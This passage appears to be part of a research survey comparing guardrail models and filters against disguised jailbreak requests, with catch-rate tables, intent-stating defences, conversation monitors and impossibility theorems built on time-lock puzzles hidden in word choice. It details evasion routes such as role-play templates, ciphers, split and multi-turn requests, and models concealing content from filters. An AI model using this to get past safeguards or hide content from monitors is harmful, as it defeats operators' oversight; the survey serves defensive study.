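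Na also argues that the guard's verdict is usually settled before it reasons. When Na had GuardReasoner write its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. But a guard that reasons reliably would also give consistent verdicts. Someone who decodes "mfnpobef" should get "lemonade" every time, even though they need to decode it to get the answer.

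A probe on the guard's internal activity provides better evidence. It estimated harm at about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict, but if these are averages, individual cases could have moved in opposite directions. Chegini and colleagues tested the effect more directly by comparing verdicts with and without reasoning in Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, and reasoning clearly changed them. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and caused only 63 new false alarms. GuardReasoner's verdicts may change less during reasoning because its training rewards it for justifying a known label.

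Na's results, like Apple's, show lower recall for the guard that reasons. At a 1% false-positive rate, GuardReasoner caught 10.1% of harmful texts, while LeanGuard caught 44.8%. These are different kinds of model, so the experiments by Chegini and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning itself lowers recall.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than GuardReasoner. This assumes that GuardReasoner reprocesses the whole request for each token it writes. If it reuses stored results instead, the difference is closer to fivefold for a 500-token request and 260 tokens of reasoning, because GuardReasoner's model is about three times as large and processes about 1.5 times as many tokens. The difference in delay would still be much greater than fivefold.

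Na limits the conclusion to small guards that learned to reason by imitating written examples. The direct comparison covers models with up to 1.24 billion parameters, but not large reasoning models, guards that use tools, or systems that check their own reasoning. Na also says that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, and expects it to help more with policies that have several steps or combine several rules. NVIDIA's CoSA result with Llama is an example of such a benefit, but the weaker result with Gemma makes the benefit uncertain.

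### What the standard tests contain

In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a broader comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA made several of the guards compared, but Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. Some guards, including IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's, appear both with and without reasoning.

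Each guard classified the same 7,232 requests, and Artificial Analysis averaged each guard's F1 scores on three test sets. It concluded that no single guard is best for every use, because the acceptable delay and number of false alarms vary by product. The comparison used each guard's own safe or unsafe verdict, so it does not show recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

The combined test set also contains few disguised harmful requests. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of the requests, mostly harmless ones from real users of a chatbot, with some jailbreaks. Another 450 came from XSTest, which mainly checks whether alarming words such as "kill" cause false alarms. The other 1,699 came from WildGuardTest, the only set that includes disguised requests by design.

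Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built WildGuardTest from 1,725 plain and disguised requests, with replies. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, uses 971 harmless requests from this set, so at most 754 are harmful. About 43% of harmful requests were disguised in the part of the training data that Rao and colleagues built in the same way. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 320 disguised harmful requests, roughly 4% of the 7,232 in the Artificial Analysis comparison.

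The NVIDIA, Apple and LeanGuard studies also tested on WildGuardTest, and reasoning did not help much there either. In NVIDIA's study, the F1 score on WildGuardTest requests was 88.5 without reasoning and 88.2 with it. In Apple's, the fine-tuned classifier's recall on those requests at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 60.2% to 23.7% with reasoning.

Detecting a harmful request behind these disguises rarely requires a long computation. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations, then had a program combine two to seven of them to disguise each plain request. *aiXamine* describes the disguises as stories, role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, which a guard can read without decoding anything. The guards in these studies also trained on WildGuardMix's training examples, whose disguises came from the same process, so their training data included many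 of the tactics in the test.

Disagreement over labels makes small differences between guards even harder to interpret. Three people labelled each WildGuardTest item, and their agreement on whether requests were harmful was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The label corrections by Liu, Gao and colleagues raised GuardReasoner's F1 score on requests by 8.8 points, but Llama Guard 3's by only 0.9. Correcting labels can therefore change the gap between two guards by far more than the 0.9 points that reasoning added on NVIDIA's standard tests.

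## Which safeguards hold up best against disguised requests?

Large general models, and safeguards that first infer what the user wants, catch the widest range of disguised requests. A small single-pass guard can catch nearly as many requests with altered spelling if its developer trains it on similar alterations. No safeguard in the published comparisons reliably caught requests spread over a conversation. Most of these comparisons ran each safeguard at its own threshold, so a higher catch rate may come with more false alarms.

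### Catch rates by type of disguise

Wang and colleagues' survey of guardrails tested nine kinds of attack against the protected model Llama 3 8B. The table covers seven of these attacks and shows the share that each of six input checks caught. The perplexity filter is static. Prompt Guard, Llama Guard and WildGuard (a guard model from the same paper as the WildGuardTest set) classify the input in a single pass. SelfDefend and GuardReasoner are deliberative. In SelfDefend, a language model summarises what the user wants, then judges the summary.

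| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | SelfDefend | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0% | 100% | 44% | 97% | 72% | 99% |
| Added gibberish (GCG) | 38% | 92% | 61% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 6% | 54% | 94% | 82% | 93% |
| Request split up within one message | 0% | 6% | 16% | 50% | 87% | 64% |
| Request in Bengali | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 42% | 65% |
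| Conversation with fixed messages | 0% | under 1% | 3% | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| Conversation that adapts to the replies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

WildGuard did about as well as GuardReasoner on handwritten jailbreaks, gibberish and rewritten requests, but worse on split requests and Bengali. The two guards have different base models and training data, so the gap on Bengali may reflect how much Bengali each base model had learned rather than the effect of reasoning.

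SelfDefend provides a cleaner comparison, because Wang and colleagues tested it with two different instructions. One was to look for a harmful part of the request, and the other, used in the table, was to summarise the user's intent first. Summarising raised the catch rate from 41% to 87% for requests split up within one message, and from 25% to 42% for Bengali. It also caused fewer false alarms. For conversations with fixed messages, however, the catch rate fell from 30% to 23%. Summarising helps when the whole request is available, but less when each message is harmless by itself.

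The choice of guard made less difference to how many attacks finally succeeded, because an attack must also get past the protected model's own refusals. On average, 23.7% of attacks succeeded without a guard, compared with 14.3% when WildGuard was the input guard, 15.0% with SelfDefend and 13.5% with GuardReasoner. WildGuard missed 80% of the Bengali requests, for example, but even without a guard, Llama 3 gave seriously harmful answers to only 4.4% of them. A protected model that refused less often would depend more on its guard.

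Wang and colleagues combined security, efficiency and usefulness into one score by averaging five measures equally: successful attacks, attacks the guard let through, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard ranked first of 13 configurations, although it let through 60% of attacks. GuardReasoner allowed the fewest successful attacks but had the highest memory use and one of the longest delays, and it ranked last as an input check. The perplexity filter ranked higher, although it let through 96% of attacks. An equal average favors filters that are fast, use little memory and rarely raise an alarm, so it is a poor guide for an operator whose main concern is disguised requests.

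### Recognising jailbreaks without recognising harm

A safeguard can catch many jailbreaks by learning what jailbreaks look like, without learning what makes a request harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested for this by giving safeguards requests for the same kinds of harm in plain and disguised form. They compared five specialised products with six general language models. The general models were briefly instructed to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, with no explanation. Because these were also single-pass verdicts, the comparison measures the value of general ability rather than reasoning.

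The test set had 330 plainly worded harmful requests, 330 harmless ones and 4,165 disguised harmful ones. Most of the disguised requests used templates such as stories or role-play. Another 548 changed the characters, for example by encoding or reversing the text, and a language model wrote the remaining 60 by repeatedly rewriting a request. The table shows results for eight of the eleven systems, with the plain and disguised rates switched from the paper's summary table. The paper appears to have swapped those columns, since its "adversarial" rates match the separate breakdown of plain requests by type of harm.

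| System | Type | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
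| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

Mariaccia and colleagues ranked the systems by a score that gave half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter each to catching plain and disguised requests:

score = ¼ · recall(disguised) + ¼ · recall(plain) + ½ · (1 − false-positive rate)

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised products. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926, and NeMo was the best specialised product, at 0.820. NeMo was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more detailed instruction. The "bitter lesson" in the paper's title is that general ability improved detection more than specialised training or handwritten rules did.

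The lesson is weaker for disguised requests alone, where DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large caught fewer than NeMo, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard did. But LLM Guard caught 80% of disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones, so it was probably detecting the disguise. The researchers' averaging supports this, because templates made up about 70% of the disguised rate, character changes 19% and rewritten requests 11%. A detector that caught every template and rewritten request but no character changes would score 81%. The researchers also found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard failed on simple encodings such as Base64.

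The score also ignores harmless requests in jailbreak form, so flagging every jailbreak template does not lower a product's score. This favours LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which look mainly for jailbreaks, but the plain requests lower their scores because neither is built to judge ordinary content. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it supplied the first labels for the data. The experiments date from January and February 2025, and the researchers expected newer general models to do better.

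A model may recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half. An operator could therefore stop some harmful replies by running the same model a second time as a judge, with no new training.

### Altered characters

The best evidence for small single-pass guards comes from Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. Their guard has 0.6 billion parameters and outputs one token, "safe" or "unsafe". They trained it on 464,092 Russian and English examples, including 38,729 that a program had disguised in one of eight ways. The program disguised both harmful and harmless examples. If it had disguised only the harmful ones, the guard could have learned to treat odd spelling as proof of harm.

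Oblakov and colleagues then tested the guard on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, in their original form and in eight disguises. The training data included five of these disguises.

| Form of the request | In the training data? | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 95.9% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 93.0% | 17.3% |
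| Random capitals | Yes | 86.4% | 19.3% |
| Extra symbols | Yes | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| Some characters replaced by symbols | Yes | 87.8% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 91.9% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 87.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewording | No | 69.3% | 10.7% |

Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English produces a simple cipher, in which each Latin letter or punctuation mark stands for a fixed Russian letter. The guard caught 87.5% of harmful requests in this form, so a single-pass guard can learn to recognize harmful requests in at least one simple cipher. Informal rewording, which changes the words as well as the characters, reduced recall the most.

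The guard's training on this cipher generalized poorly. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the wrong-layout examples from an earlier version's training data, the share of wrong-layout requests it missed rose from 36% to 63%. Another early version, trained on a mapping that differed from the test mapping for six letters, missed 67.5%. The released version, trained on the same mapping as the test, missed 12.5%, although other changes to its training may account for some of the improvement. An attacker who invents a new mapping would probably undo much of this gain.

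The researchers also ran 14 other guards on the disguised requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest, about 13%, but wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters missed 15% but wrongly flagged only 5%, so its F1 score was higher (0.89 versus 0.85). Training on disguises brought the small guard close to the performance of Qwen3Guard, which is 13 times its size. The small guard took 14.3 milliseconds per request, while Qwen3Guard took 152.7.

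These results probably overstate the guard's performance, because the same team wrote the test and used it while developing the guard. The team held back a separate set of 156 Russian attacks until the guard was finished, and the guard caught 91% of them. That set contains no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

### Stories and other fluent disguises

Extra computation helps against a harmful request disguised as a story only if it uncovers the request. Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks had all passed a perplexity filter. The researchers used the same 100 prompts to test four safeguards that alter a request and check the results. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded against six protected models.

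| Safeguard | What it does | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Scrambles characters in ten copies and takes a vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes up to half the text from the end and checks what is left | 13.2% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the request seven times, keeping its meaning, and takes a vote | 16.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the text in seven copies, has a model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | 10.7% |

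These methods were designed or tested mainly against attacks such as GCG, which rely on a string that small changes can break, whereas a story doesn't depend on exact wording. Paraphrasing a scene in which a grandmother teaches her grandson to make lemonade still leaves a request for the recipe. If a third of the words are hidden, a language model can usually restore them from the plot.

The averages depend on two of the protected models, since the other four refused every attack without any safeguard. Self-Denoised Smoothing reduced the success rate of attacks on IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, but increased it on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 36%. SmoothLLM increased it on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. With so many comparisons on only 100 prompts, some of these changes may be due to chance, but the results give little reason to expect voting to protect models.

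Stating the user's intent worked much better. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained protected models to begin every reply by explaining what the user was trying to get. The training data contained 100 disguised harmful requests and five to ten times as many harmless ones. For each harmful request, a larger model received both the plain and disguised versions and wrote an explanation of how one led to the other, which was followed by a refusal. The harmless examples paired a statement of intent with a normal answer, so that the models would not associate stating the intent with refusing.

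Yeo and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests. In the rewriting attack, a language model wrote 15 versions of a request per round for up to three rounds, using earlier replies to improve them. The template attack combined a handwritten jailbreak with a string of tokens found by automated search. The story attack used one fixed template that nests stories inside one another. The table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

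| Attack | Protected model | No added defence | Instructed to analyse intent | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Rewriting | Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| Template and search | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Template and search | Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Template and search | GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 48% | 0% |
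| Nested stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Nested stories | Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| Nested stories | GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Instructing the models to analyse intent stopped the fixed story template, but not the attacks that adapted to the model. Qwen in particular often described the intent wrongly and then complied. Training improved the descriptions. Yeo and colleagues gave the trained models' descriptions to the original models, along with rewritten requests that had previously worked. Far fewer of these attacks then succeeded on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but the descriptions helped Qwen less.

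Training on ordinary refusals had almost no effect on the rewriting attack, which still succeeded at least 96% of the time. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of stating intent, because the ordinary training contained no disguised requests. In a closer comparison, the researchers took a version of Llama that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained it with and without statements of intent. The statements again made the model much harder to jailbreak.

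Separate classifiers provided less protection. The rewriting attack still succeeded more than half the time when either OpenAI's moderation tool or Llama Guard 3 screened the traffic. An automated judge scored all the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if a reply got the top score for harm, so these figures exclude partly harmful answers. Yeo and colleagues left out ciphers because the cipher attack they considered succeeded less than half the time even on undefended models. The study is therefore strong evidence that deliberation helps against fluent disguises, but it doesn't test encoded text, where deliberation should in theory have the clearest advantage.

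### When more thinking helps

Before Yeo and colleagues changed what a model reasons about, an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), had tested the effect of how much it reasons. In it, Zaremba and colleagues attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models used before answering. For many types of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had not been trained against those attacks.

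Later results are more mixed. The intent study supports the general idea, but in Apple's experiments, guards that reasoned caught fewer harmful texts at strict thresholds than guards that didn't. Reasoning models can also fail badly when the attack changes. With no safeguard added, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, refused all 100 of Pratap and colleagues' single-message attacks. When they spread attacks over four messages, 75.7% succeeded.

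However, the OpenAI study also found that more thinking did not reliably reduce the success of attacks when it was unclear whether an answer would break the policy. For example, if the lemonade policy doesn't mention lemon syrup and a user asks how to make some, a guard can reason correctly that syrup and water make lemonade, but it still can't tell whether the company meant to ban syrup. An attacker can look for wordings that exploit such gaps, and only a clearer policy will close them.

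Even undisguised requests cause disagreement when it is unclear whether they should be blocked. In the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, the six general models caught all the plainly worded requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They caught only 3% to 30% of the plainly worded requests for "expert advice", probably because many policies allow a chatbot to give it. These models answered without reasoning, but reasoning would not have shown them which policy the test used.

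Reasoning can itself be misled, so a guard that thinks for longer may also talk itself into the wrong verdict.

### Requests spread over a conversation

Pratap and colleagues also tested a safeguard made for attacks that build up over several messages. A sequential monitor scores the whole conversation after each message and adds up the evidence. The published design did not specify how to add it up, so Pratap and colleagues used a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

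Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the evidence after message i, which is positive if the conversation looks more like an attack than ordinary use and negative otherwise. The total G starts at 0 and never falls below it, and the monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold.

Suppose a user asks in separate messages about juicing lemons, dissolving sugar, chilling a jug and the quantities for one litre. If the evidence from the four messages is −0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, CUSUM's running total, which cannot fall below 0, is 0, then 0.2, 0 and 0.5. With a threshold of 2, the monitor raises no alarm. CUSUM detects attacks quickly if they push the total steadily upwards, but polite, harmless-looking messages may never do so.

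Of 6,000 four-message conversations with the six protected models, 2,526 ended in a successful attack. The monitor flagged 306 of these (12.1%) and 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%). Successful attacks therefore made up only 37% of the conversations it flagged, compared with the 42% expected from flagging conversations at random.

These figures may understate how well conversation monitors can work. Half of the conversations used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, and Pratap and colleagues combined the results, so a good language-model scorer could have done better than the average suggests. The "clean" conversations were those that did not end in a successful attack, so some of the 523 alarms may have been for attacks that failed. The monitor's developers had reported a 93% success rate on their benchmark, where the individual messages looked more suspicious.

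Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem is not limited to one monitor. They tested safeguards against conversations that adapted to the protected model's replies. GradientCuff, the best input or internal check, caught 29%, and GuardReasoner caught 4%. GradientCuff examines how sensitive the protected model's refusals are to small changes in the request. The attacker in this test kept adjusting its approach for each target, while many of the other attacks used fixed prompts, so part of the low catch rate may come from the attacker's persistence rather than from spreading the request over several messages.

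### False alarms on harmless but unusual text

Guards that learn to catch disguises also tend to block harmless text that looks similar. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of harmless requests in their original form, but 26.2% of the same requests when they were typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers can produce such text when they forget to switch layouts.

An overall false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose 1,000 of a million harmless requests are in the wrong layout. Flagging 26.2% of them adds 262 false alarms, which raises the overall rate by less than 0.03 percentage points, but more than a quarter of the people who made this mistake would have their requests blocked.

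A larger model did not solve the problem. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a model with 32 billion parameters to teach their guard the types of request that were hardest for it. On a sample of these, the larger model flagged 82.7% of harmless requests in the wrong layout, compared with 25.3% for the small guard. Greater general ability, which helped in the comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues, therefore does not guarantee good judgement on every unusual form of text.

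More training data did not solve the problem either. In six further rounds of training, reducing either false alarms or missed harmful requests on disguised text repeatedly increased the other. One round, meant to reduce unnecessary blocking, cut false alarms from 61% to 20% on a public set of harmless but alarming requests, and from 26.2% to 22.2% on wrong-layout text. But the guard missed 11.6% of disguised harmful requests, up from 9.7%, and the researchers did not adopt the change. They could not tell whether the data or the guard's small size caused the trade-off.

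Technical subjects cause false alarms even when the text is spelled normally. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 37.3% of harmless replies about cybercrime and 29.1% of those about weapons. It also flagged 35.6% of XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words, while the median for the 35 guards compared was 10%. A security engineer or a chemistry teacher would probably see these errors far more often than most users.

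Working out the user's intent seems to reduce false alarms. After training to state intent, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of the harmless XSTest prompts. In one example, a user asked how to "smash" an exam, and the trained model correctly interpreted this as doing well. But Yeo and colleagues did not test harmless requests in ciphers or odd spelling, so an operator whose users post code, puzzles or text in several scripts would need to measure false alarms on each separately.

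## Is there a limit that no fast filter can escape?

A 2025 theorem shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can work for every possible model and every possible disguise of a harmful request. The theorem doesn't show how often real filters fail, and it doesn't apply to a filter that gets about as much computing time as the model.

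### What the theorem states

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter whose developer can send requests to a model and read the replies but can't see the model's internal workings. The filter has to let most innocent requests through, since otherwise it could block everything.

According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model and a way of disguising harmful requests so that the model answers them, but no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent ones.

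The formal version is in Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Let M be an ordinary model that takes time t per token, and G a program that writes innocent requests. For some number ε between 0 and 1, there is always an altered model M′ and a disguising program G′ with these properties:

1. When G′ disguises a harmful request, M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to the undisguised request.
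2. When G writes an innocent request, M′ almost always responds exactly as M would.
3. For any filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, the chance of flagging a request from G′ differs from the chance of flagging one from G by at most δ. This δ shrinks as the cryptographic keys get longer.

The two chances in the last property are the filter's recall r on the disguised requests and its false-positive rate f, so

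r ≤ f + δ

If δ is tiny, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests catches only about 1% of the disguised ones, which is no better than flagging 1% of all requests at random.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed number of sequential steps to solve. In 1996, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the version used here.

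In a toy example, the creator chooses two primes, 11 and 23, and publishes their product, 253. The solver must start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253. The results are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help.

The creator knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 leaves 144, so the creator can calculate 2¹⁴⁴ instead and get the same final remainder, 71. The saving is small here, but the exponent would stay below 220 even if the puzzle required a billion squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from their product.

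G′ locks the harmful request with the puzzle's solution. The locked request looks like random digits, which would be suspicious if the user sent them openly, so G′ hides them in its choice of words. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. G′ uses the locked request instead, and the resulting text might read as an ordinary question about the weather. A perplexity filter would not flag it, because its words are as predictable as those of any innocent request.

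M′ can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request, which might be for a lemonade recipe. A fast filter can recover the digits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the digits from random ones.

The number of sequential steps matters more than total computation, as in the earlier comparison of single passes with written reasoning. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, explains that the puzzle resists even a filter that runs many checks in parallel. A small guard that reasons for as many steps as the protected model could therefore escape the theorem's limit, while a much larger guard that makes one quick pass might not.

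Cryptographers assume, from decades of experience, that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes. Nobody has proved this, and a large quantum computer would break the assumption. Other time-lock puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their proof works with those.

### How far the theorem reaches

M′ is built for the proof. It contains a puzzle solver to unlock harmful requests and a way to recognise them, and it then answers them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken.

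Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that look artificial in theory have often become real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that run on a cryptocurrency network, that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They also argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, so one counterexample is enough. This argument is convincing for a regulator screening an unknown model, but weaker for a company that trained its own model and has no reason to think it contains a hidden puzzle solver.

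Ordinary models can still do more work on a request than a fast guard can. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this gap leaves several commercial chatbots open to attack. It also found that guards that reason could detect the attacks reliably, but only with 3 to 70 times the delay.

The required difference in speed is also uncertain, because the theorem establishes only that some ε exists. Suppose the model takes a trillion steps. Ignoring constant factors, if ε is 0.5, the theorem covers only filters that are more than a million times faster than the model. If ε is 0.9, it covers any filter that is more than about 16 times faster. Ball and colleagues point out that most guards are much smaller than the models they protect, but a smaller guard doesn't necessarily take few enough sequential steps for the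 theorem to apply.

A filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues set this case aside because an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. But judging a request is different from answering it, and the results of Mariaccia and colleagues suggest that a second copy of a model can catch some requests that the first would answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since a disguise might fool the second copy too.

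The theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read the protected model's internal activity. M′ has to unlock the hidden request before answering it, and a probe might detect the request at that point. The operator can also filter the reply. If M′ answers with a readable lemonade recipe, even a word list will catch it.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that attackers will apparently always get past developers' protections. This goes further than the theorem, which leaves all these options open. Ball and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. Their proof concerns the time a filter spends on a request, not a company's budget, and an operator could run long checks on only a small share of traffic.

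### Filters that read or rewrite text

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for filters that read the reply as well as the request. The altered model uses the same kind of puzzle to hide harmful content in the wording of a harmless-looking reply. No efficient filter can distinguish these replies from harmless ones, even one that runs for longer than the model did.

This result depends on how the proof defines harm. A reply counts as harmful if some process, which may run far longer than the model or the filter, can unlock something harmful in it. This process can represent the reply's eventual effect on the world. If a lemonade recipe is locked inside a weather report, the report is harmful only once someone spends the time to unlock it. The researchers acknowledge that filtering replies is easy when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore covers a model that deliberately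 hides things from the filter, but not the more common case where a jailbroken model writes out forbidden instructions in plain language.

They also prove stronger limits for models that cooperate with an attacker. The table compares the results. A filter is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, as is true of nearly every practical program.

| What the filter does | Filters that fail | What the proof requires |
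|---|---|---|
| Reads requests | Those much faster than the model | The model solves time-lock puzzles |
| Reads requests | All polynomial-time filters | The model shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that attackers can use |
| Rewrites requests | All polynomial-time filters | The model shares a secret key with the attacker, and the request carries a hidden mark that survives rewriting |
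| Reads requests and replies | Efficient filters, including some slower than the model | The model hides a puzzle in its reply, and a slower process judges the harm |

The result on rewriting covers only changes that leave the hidden mark intact, so it does not rule out safeguards that restate a request before judging it. Ball and colleagues say nobody can yet make a mark that survives every edit, and a restatement that keeps only the user's apparent aim might remove the mark.

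### Is judging meaning impossible in general?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can judge meaning perfectly. They start from the fact that models write computer programs, and that an operator may want to forbid programs that do certain things. Rice's theorem (1953) proves that any question about what programs do is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly.

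Suppose a program runs some calculation and prints a lemonade recipe only if the calculation ends. To determine whether the program will print the recipe, a filter has to know whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, so a perfect filter for it exists, though the list may be a poor description of what the operator wants to prevent. They also show that if the model's replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists for any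 policy, because there are only finitely many possible replies. In principle, the filter could be an enormous table with the right verdict for each reply, but building one may be impractical.

Undecidability also sets no minimum on the average error rate. Suppose 99.9% of a model's replies come from a finite list of texts. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on the list would never pass a forbidden reply, and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of replies. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for every policy, but that no general method can construct it when the policy is undecidable. They caution that a low average error gives little protection against attackers, who look for the cases that the filter gets wrong.

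The argument is weaker still for ordinary instructions. Amer and colleagues extend it to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but their proof assumes a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. People don't do this, so the proof doesn't show that it is undecidable whether a recipe would help someone make lemonade.

An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by watching what a program does instead of predicting it from the program's text. If the policy forbids a specific action, such as deleting a file, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it in time enforces the policy perfectly.

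### Codes and harmless pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also give two arguments that apply to texts of limited length. One concerns replies in code. Suppose a policy forbids lemonade recipes, and a user and a model share a code in which a certain weather report stands for one. A filter that reads only the report can't determine whether the user has the code. If the policy also forbids every text that some user could decode into a forbidden one, it has to forbid the weather report and, by the same reasoning, every other text, so a policy of this kind can only permit all texts or none.

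This conclusion holds only if the model can apply any code accurately and the filter reads only the reply. Disguises often make models less accurate. Glukhov and colleagues say their proof does not cover checks that read the request and reply together, which could detect the user's instructions for the code. They also did not consider methods that read a model's internal activity.

They also argue that permitted pieces can add up to something forbidden, as when a user splits up the lemonade request. If the user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that sees one conversation at a time can't connect them, however much computation it uses. In the extreme case, a model with only two permitted replies could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit per conversation. A 500-character recipe stored at 8 digits per character would take 4,000 conversations, and an operator who monitored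 accounts would probably notice that many.

Splitting a request works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. A model may give out single letters freely, for example, because someone who knew which letters spell out a recipe, and in what order, would already have the recipe. The danger is therefore greatest when the user understands the plan and lacks only a few ordinary-looking parts. Glukhov and colleagues note that an operator could prevent such combinations by allowing only approved requests and replies, after checking how they combine, but this would turn the model into a large lookup table. They recommend borrowing from computer security instead, by monitoring users and limiting which data and tools each user can reach through the model.

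## What is gained by reading the reply and passing doubtful cases to a slower check?

A user can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful reply has to contain the forbidden information in a form that the user can understand. A check that reads the reply can therefore catch requests that it would have missed on arrival. Reading every reply with a good classifier takes a lot of compute, so some companies use a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In Anthropic's tests, combining reply-reading with a cascade made a safeguard harder to break and greatly reduced the compute it needed.

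### Why the reply is easier to recognise

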